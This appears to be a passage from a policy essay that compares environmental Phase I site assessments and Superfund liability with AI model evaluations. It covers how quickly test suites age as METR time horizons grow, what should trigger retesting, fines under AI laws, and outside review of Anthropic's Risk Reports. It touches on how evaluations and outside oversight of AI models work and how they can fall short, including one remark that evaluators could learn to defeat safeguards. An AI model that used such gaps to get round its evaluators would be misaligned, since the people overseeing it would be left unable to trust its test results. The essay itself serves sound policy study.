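Each part of the assessment expires on its own date. Suppose the assessor interviewed the shoe seller on 10 January, searched for records and liens on 20 January, visited the shop on 3 February and signed the declaration on 20 February. The interview expires on 9 July. If the sale closes on 15 July, the buyer has to update the interview, although everything else is still in date. ASTM's 2021 standard requires the report to give the date of each part, so a buyer can't count from the date on the cover.

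A buyer can use an older report as a source of information but has to update it. A buyer who doesn't fails one of the conditions for protection, even if nothing at the site has changed. A fixed time limit is easy to check but fits some sites badly, because an empty field may hardly change in five years, while a busy workshop may spill solvent the day after the inspection.

### How fast a test suite ages

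For models, a test can go out of date as well as a result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizon for AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. After t months, the horizon of the best models has therefore grown by a factor of:

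growth = 2^(t/3.6)

The doubling used to take longer, about seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The table compares the two rates.

| Time since the suite was new | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

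Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they can complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. If the hardest tasks in a new suite take a person 80 hours, the best models will be able to complete half of them less than six months from now at the current rate of progress. To keep the best models below that level for two years, the suite would need tasks that take a person more than 2,700 hours, which is longer than most people work in a year.

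METR has already had to replace its tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks in its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because someone has to spend days on each one to time it. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

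These estimates affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that would shift the date when a suite becomes too easy by about four months.

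Tests of judgement may last longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Developers therefore probably can't yet rely on their models to write replacement tests. On this task, however, the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

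The doubling time measures change from one model to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a separate curve to each model's results and plots each horizon against the model's release date. On this trend, if a model has a four-hour horizon in March, a newer model will have an eight-hour one by July, but the first model's horizon won't have doubled. The 3.6 months therefore indicate how soon a developer will need harder tests for its next models, not when the last model's result expires. That result goes out of date when someone trains the model further, gives it better tools or finds a better way to use it.

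### What should trigger a new test

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for retesting. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested its models every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had missed a deadline by three days. Its staff had used the delay to improve their elicitation, a small example of the conflict between the schedule and better methods.

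Anthropic's change from testing every three months to every six was reasonable, because four rushed tests a year may well find less than two good ones. But six months now covers much more progress than it did then. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, it grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At the current rate, it grows that much in three months.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each describes its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report could therefore be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic must also publish separate analyses for significantly more capable models, which reduces this problem as long as the company notices that a model qualifies.

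Other triggers respond to changes in the model or its use:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Anthropic's Risk Reports; six-monthly updates under the EU Code, with some exceptions | A large change just after the last report |
| More training | Anthropic's earlier rule of a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing | A little fine-tuning that adds a dangerous skill |
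| New tools or wider access | OpenAI's rule for a significant change in how it offers a model | Tools that users connect themselves |
| Released weights | OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned versions before release | Anything that outsiders do to the model afterwards |

An expiry date is a good backstop, because techniques developed elsewhere improve even when the developer changes nothing. The other triggers are better for sudden changes. An expiry date is of little use for released weights because the developer can't recall them, so the test before release needs a larger safety margin.

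Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how briefly a finding can last. The company's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, 118 days after the report's cutoff date, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

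The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Under a 180-day limit like the one for land, the August findings would not yet have expired.

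### The owner's duties after the purchase

A thorough, current Phase I assessment satisfies only one condition of the buyer's protection. To qualify as a bona fide prospective purchaser, the buyer must also show that all disposal took place before the purchase and that it has no disqualifying ties to a liable party. After the purchase, it must take reasonable steps to deal with the contamination, cooperate with those cleaning it up, obey land-use restrictions and give any notices the law requires.

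In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a buyer liable even though it had met the first condition. Ashley had bought part of a former fertiliser plant in South Carolina to redevelop it, and sued an earlier operator to recover cleanup costs. The trial court accepted that Ashley had made all appropriate inquiries. But the company had failed to clean out and fill old sumps, which are pits that collect liquid, after the structures above them came down. The Fourth Circuit agreed that this was not appropriate care and upheld the trial court's decision to assign Ashley 5% of the costs.

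The rule gives buyers a reason to look before they buy and to act on what they find. A buyer of the corner shop who learns of the PCE can keep its protection only if it deals with the vapour. This works only if somebody checks what owners do later, and there is little evidence that anyone does so routinely. In 2010 EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, set out to examine whether owners of brownfields were keeping up these duties, but did not complete that part of the work.

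If the dry cleaner's company no longer exists and the new owner has met every condition for protection from liability, the public may have to pay for the cleanup. A buyer who relied on a careless assessment may be able to sue the assessor, though the contract may limit the claim.

### What a developer gains or loses by testing

None of the three AI laws described earlier offers a developer a similar bargain. They penalise companies that fail to follow the required procedures, whether or not the model does any harm:

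| Law | Maximum penalty | What can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models, or refusal to give the Commission access for an evaluation |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing document, a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident or a departure from the developer's own framework |
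| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Broadly the same as California |

The European Commission has been able to impose its fines since 2 August 2026, and they could be large enough to matter to any developer. A $1 million fine is a much weaker deterrent when renting the chips for a training run above California's threshold costs about $70 million, by the 2024 estimate.

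When a developer tests its models, it complies with these laws and gathers evidence of reasonable care, which may help if someone sues it. In California, a wrong clean result is not in itself a violation, because the ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. ASTM judges a Phase I assessment by a similar standard.

A developer also takes a risk by testing. If it finds a dangerous capability, it may have to delay the release and pay for safeguards, and the test results could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. The buyer of the corner shop takes a similar risk, but can still qualify for protection from liability after finding the PCE. A developer that finds a hazard and handles it well has no such statutory protection.

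California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A commitment to test every model after 180 days, for example, is easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate". The law limits how vague a framework can be by requiring it to cover certain subjects, but leaves much of the detail to the developer.

European product law may change the incentive more than the AI Act does. A revised directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like Superfund, it imposes liability without fault. A company may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defence. The defence would probably not cover a defect that a well-known test would have revealed.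 It is unclear how courts will apply the directive to a general-purpose model that someone deliberately misuses.

### Thirty-five reports that EPA had not checked

Whatever the law requires, it can only work as intended if someone notices when an inquiry falls short. In *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted*, Copper, Kim and colleagues (2011), writing for the Inspector General, examined 35 reports of all appropriate inquiries. Eight EPA grants worth $2.14 million had paid for them. None of the 35 contained every element the reviewers looked for:

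| Problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion not in the wording ASTM required | 35 | 100% |
| Statement of the assessor's qualifications missing, abbreviated or modified | 16 | 46% |
| No signature from the environmental professional | 9 | 26% |
| No statement on data gaps | 7 | 20% |

The other 19 reports had a nearly complete statement of qualifications, but the wording was inconsistent, such as "we" where only one person had signed. EPA staff missed these problems because the agency relied on assessors to certify their own compliance. A manager in the brownfields office told the reviewers that "as a general rule, nobody" there read the reports.

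EPA disputed much of this in Stanislaus (2011), *OSWER Revised Response to "EPA Office of Inspector General (OIG) Evaluation Report"*. Stanislaus headed the EPA office responsible for the programme, and he attached an opinion from the agency's lawyers. The lawyers pointed out that assessors need to report only significant data gaps, so the seven reports that mentioned none may have complied. They also argued that all 35 reports contained an opinion, and that the reviewers should have judged those opinions by the federal rule, which prescribes no exact wording. They rejected the term "self-certify" because EPA had deliberately avoided it when writing the rule.

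The objections about wording are convincing and make the finding of 35 failures out of 35 much less alarming, but they don't explain the nine unsigned reports. Stanislaus agreed that every report should have a signature and the required declarations. Without a signature, a reader can't be sure that a qualified person took responsibility for the work.

The sample can't give a national rate either. The reviewers chose two of the three regions partly because regional staff there had many grants to oversee, and nine of the reports came from a single grant in the Northern Mariana Islands that the reviewers picked by judgement.

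More importantly, Copper and colleagues checked documents but did not sample any soil, so they could not establish whether an assessor had missed contamination. A report's signature and wording are not reliable measures of how careful the investigation was, since an assessor could complete the paperwork correctly and still overlook contamination from a dry cleaner.

EPA's remedy had the same limit. The agency promised a checklist, yearly checks on a random 10% of assessment grants that had produced an assessment, and an audit of at least one report in each of its ten regions. These checks would cover only the paperwork, because EPA staff do not review the analysis or conclusions, as Stanislaus noted. Outside the grant programme, EPA's lawyers expected buyers to make sure the work was good because the buyers would be liable. This gives buyers who plan to keep the land a real incentive to check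 the work, but the incentive is weaker if they just want a report on file quickly.

### Who chooses the assessor

In both fields, the party that most wants a quick answer usually chooses and pays the assessor. For land, that party is the buyer, or the community that received an EPA grant. The federal definition of an environmental professional sets a minimum for education and experience but does not require independence from the client. For models, the developer's own staff usually do most of the testing, and they need no licence like the one an engineer or geologist may hold.

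The buyer of the corner shop has some reason to want the truth, because it may acquire the solvent contamination along with the property. An AI developer has less reason to look for a hazard that would mainly harm outsiders.

Some outside review of models now exists. The EU Code expects companies to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. It calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and suggest the lowest for minor updates and the highest for step changes in capability. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internals, train it further and see comprehensive information about it.

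Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The oversight trust can also request a review. Reviewers need experience with evaluations and the ways they can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who have 30 days to comment publicly. It is unclear whether the November filing requires a review, because that depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

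The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Like the Inspector General's review, it could reveal that a document is missing without revealing a hazard that the assessment overlooked. As a separate check, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report and can report suspected violations anonymously.

Two outside reviews from the autumn of 2026 had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then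 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. METR's readers got a better-informed opinion but saw less of the evidence behind it.

### Would independent assessors be better?

Outsiders can notice what a company's own staff have stopped questioning. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, and readers would not otherwise have heard about this disagreement. METR's request for material also led Anthropic to notice the fourth break-in, which its own search had missed. Outside evaluators with stable access can also repeat a test, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

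The objections concern security and staff time. An evaluator who can train a model further may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several developers may carry technical knowledge between them. Someone at the company also has to arrange access and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file and a single person to handle requests. That seems plausible for most tests, but much less so when a small evaluator would have to protect secrets as valuable as the model itself from theft by a state.

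Independence is also a matter of degree. An outside firm that the developer selects, pays and can replace may hesitate to deliver bad news. Grantees hired professionals to write the 35 brownfields reports, but this did not ensure that the reports were complete, because nobody at EPA was reading them. An outside assessor needs the expertise to find faults and the freedom to publish them, and someone with the power to act needs to read the findings.

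Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for writing some of this into law. He wants frontier developers to face testing and auditing requirements and to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could follow a model through training instead of seeing it for a few days before release, which would help with results that go out of date in months. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may gradually adopt their assumptions, so a law would have to settle who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and how long they stay.
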